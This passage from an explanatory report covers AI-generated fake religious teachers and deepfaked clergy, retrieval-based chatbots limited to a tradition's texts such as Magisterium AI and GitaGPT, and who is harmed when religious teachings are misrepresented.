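More recent incidents involve invented teachers with much larger audiences. Yang Mun, an AI-generated monk in a saffron robe, has more than 2.5 million followers on Instagram. Three experts who reviewed his videos for Columbia News Service's *Millions Found Comfort in a Buddhist Monk. But He Was Never Real* (2026) said he speaks in generic wellness phrases with no basis in Buddhist scripture. His website describes him as a real person and sells a "30-day healing journey" for $49.99. His creator, an Israeli marketer named Shalev Hani, claims to have made more than $300,000 from him.

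In one video, Yang Mun recommends drinking coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for back and hip pain. Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, said "This is not Buddhist at all" when she watched it during an interview for a Religion News Service story that America Magazine published in August 2026.

Rabbi Goldman, an AI-generated character on Instagram, attributed antisemitic conspiracy theories to Judaism. In one video, the character claimed that Jews use empty private jets to evade taxes. The account had more than 1.4 million followers when it went offline in March 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *Meta removes antisemitic AI account ‘Rabbi Goldman’ after backlash* (2026). Copies soon appeared. The Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, counted 12 AI-generated rabbis on Instagram with a combined 2.1 million followers. An AI-generated summary from the OECD,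 *AI-Generated Fake Rabbis Spread Antisemitism on TikTok* (2026), describes another network of at least 49 accounts with more than 950,000 followers.

Deepfakes have also attributed made-up statements to real clergy. Zeale's *AI deepfakes are targeting elderly Catholics* reports that in August 2025 the Catholic bishop Robert Barron warned followers about fabricated videos that used his face and voice, including one about an invented fight in a Chicago restaurant.

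These cases are weak evidence of how accurately models answer questions, because a model asked to write a sales pitch for a fake monk will write one even if it could have explained Buddhism well. But they show how easily one person can now give a false teaching the appearance of religious authority. Labels don't reliably warn viewers, since Instagram, for example, marks a video as AI-generated only if the account's owner discloses it or Meta's systems detect it.

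### Systems limited to a tradition's documents

One response to these problems is a chatbot that answers only from a tradition's own texts. Magisterium AI, made by the company Longbeard, does this for Catholicism. In 2024 it used about 5,700 documents of official Church teaching and 2,300 works of theology and philosophy, according to USCCB's *Catholic chat bot* (2024), a Catholic News Service report on the American bishops' website. By July 2025 the collection had grown to 27,000 documents, and Longbeard claimed up to 100,000 monthly users, according to The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025).

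A system of this kind searches its library for passages that seem relevant to the question, and the model writes an answer from them. It can copy quotations instead of recalling them and link to the documents so users can check. When asked about Islam in one demonstration, Magisterium AI stated that the Church "regards Muslims with esteem" and cited six documents.

That answer comes from the Second Vatican Council and reflects current teaching. But a library of Catholic documents could also include the decrees of the Council of Vienne, which in 1312 told Christian rulers to suppress the Muslim call to prayer in their lands. Both councils have official standing, but a system has to treat the later one as the Church's current teaching and give a theologian's opinion less weight than either. An accurate quotation doesn't show whether the system has weighted its sources correctly.

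Catholic News Service found that Magisterium AI answered "no" when asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship. This appears to misstate the Church's position. The Vatican ruled out blessing same-sex unions in 2021, but in December 2023 it allowed priests to give informal blessings to same-sex couples. The system may have relied on the older document. When Catholic News Service raised the example, Longbeard's chief executive, Matthew Sanders, said the system's answers may not all be perfect and that users should talk to a human being if an answer seems wrong.

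That single question is weak evidence about the system as a whole, and there seems to be no systematic outside test of Magisterium AI. Islamic systems have had more scrutiny. Abbas and colleagues found that retrieval improved answers to open questions about Islam, but they were testing their own system. An audit by Mushtaq and colleagues found that neither Ansari nor Fanar did better than GPT-4o on citations. The audit wasn't fully independent, since three of its authors work at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, where Fanar was developed, but Fanar still came last.

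Choosing the passages is difficult even for people. In another part of IslamicEval, Mubarak and colleagues had three specialists decide whether each passage directly answered a question. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.28 for the Quran and 0.24 for hadiths. If specialists can't agree on which passages answer a question, there is no settled standard for judging a retrieval system's choices.

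A smaller library is easier to choose but represents fewer people. America Magazine describes Shaykh AI, a chatbot that uses only the approved teachings of one Sufi teacher in Vancouver and tells users it isn't a spiritual authority. It may represent that teacher well, but someone who asked it what Sufis believe would get only that teacher's version.

GitaGPT answers in the character of Krishna, drawing on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. Its founder, Vikas Sahu, asked in ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026), "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" The religion scholar Liz Bucar replied, in effect, that a sacred text needs a community to interpret it. Disagreement among the Gita's commentators supports Bucar's point. Shankara read it as teaching that the self is ultimately identical with God, while Madhva read the same verses as teaching that the two are forever distinct.

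When a chatbot represents a single living teacher, that teacher can check its answers, but few traditions have anyone who could do so with the same authority. Researchers at the University of Texas trained a system on more than 1,000 hours of lectures by Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk in New York, and invited him to try it. He told Religion News Service that it performed very well and could point him to the moment in a video where he had made a statement.

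### Who is harmed

The best-documented harm is to people who trusted a fake teacher. Maria Wickersham, who has struggled with anxiety since childhood, had found comfort in Yang Mun's videos. She told Columbia News Service that learning the truth "feels like a betrayal" and made her wonder whom she could trust. Others lost money, though the amounts come from the sellers: Hani's report of his own earnings and a claim on Rabbi Goldman's website of more than 4,000 sales of the guide.

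The more serious danger for believers is acting on the wrong rule. If a Catholic parent baptised a dying baby with Gatorade, the Church would not consider the baptism valid. A Maliki who followed a Hanafi ruling on marriage could enter a marriage that her own school considers invalid. These are still fears, since the person who asked about Gatorade was a journalist, and there seems to be no well-documented case of someone acting on another school's ruling because of a chatbot.

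Outsiders may come away with a distorted view of a tradition because they know too little to notice mistakes. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan makes this argument in U.S. Catholic's *AI’s inherent biases yield a false view of the church*. She thinks AI can be an excellent conversation partner for someone who knows Catholicism well, but can harm people who know nothing about it or already believe conspiracy theories. Judging by their follower counts, fake AI rabbis on TikTok may have reached millions of people, though those counts don't show what viewers came to believe or do. According to JNS's *Report exposes network of fake AI ‘rabbis’ promoting antisemitism on TikTok* (2026), the Combat Antisemitism Movement says the fake rabbis incite violence against Jews.

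Small traditions have fewer people to correct errors. Hundreds of Catholics criticised Father Justin online, and Catholic Answers changed it almost immediately. Jewish groups and a member of Congress objected to Rabbi Goldman before the account came down. Yang Mun was still online in August 2026, although that may be because bland wellness advice breaks fewer of Instagram's rules than antisemitism does. A community with few English-speaking scholars, such as the Zaydis, would probably find it harder to get a mistake noticed, but this harm too is feared rather than documented.

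When a minority within a large tradition asks a model for its dissenting view, the model may give the official one instead. The Women's Ordination Conference, which campaigns for the Catholic Church to ordain women, once asked ChatGPT to write a declaration in favour of women's ordination. According to U.S. Catholic, the answer repeated the Church's ban. It was accurate about official teaching but no use to the campaigners.

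Concern about misrepresentation is much easier to document than harm. In a poll by the research firm Barna, 94% of 442 American Protestant pastors said they were wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, as Mbah reports in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* (November 2026). So did 83% of practising Christians and 74% of all US adults. Barna ran the survey in late 2025 with Gloo, which sells AI products to churches, and the published results measure worry, not observed mistakes. Six in ten pastors wanted AI to explain the main interpretations of a disputed passage without choosing one. Only 26% of practising Christians agreed, and another 26% wanted AI to say which interpretation is best or correct, which would risk presenting a disputed matter as settled.
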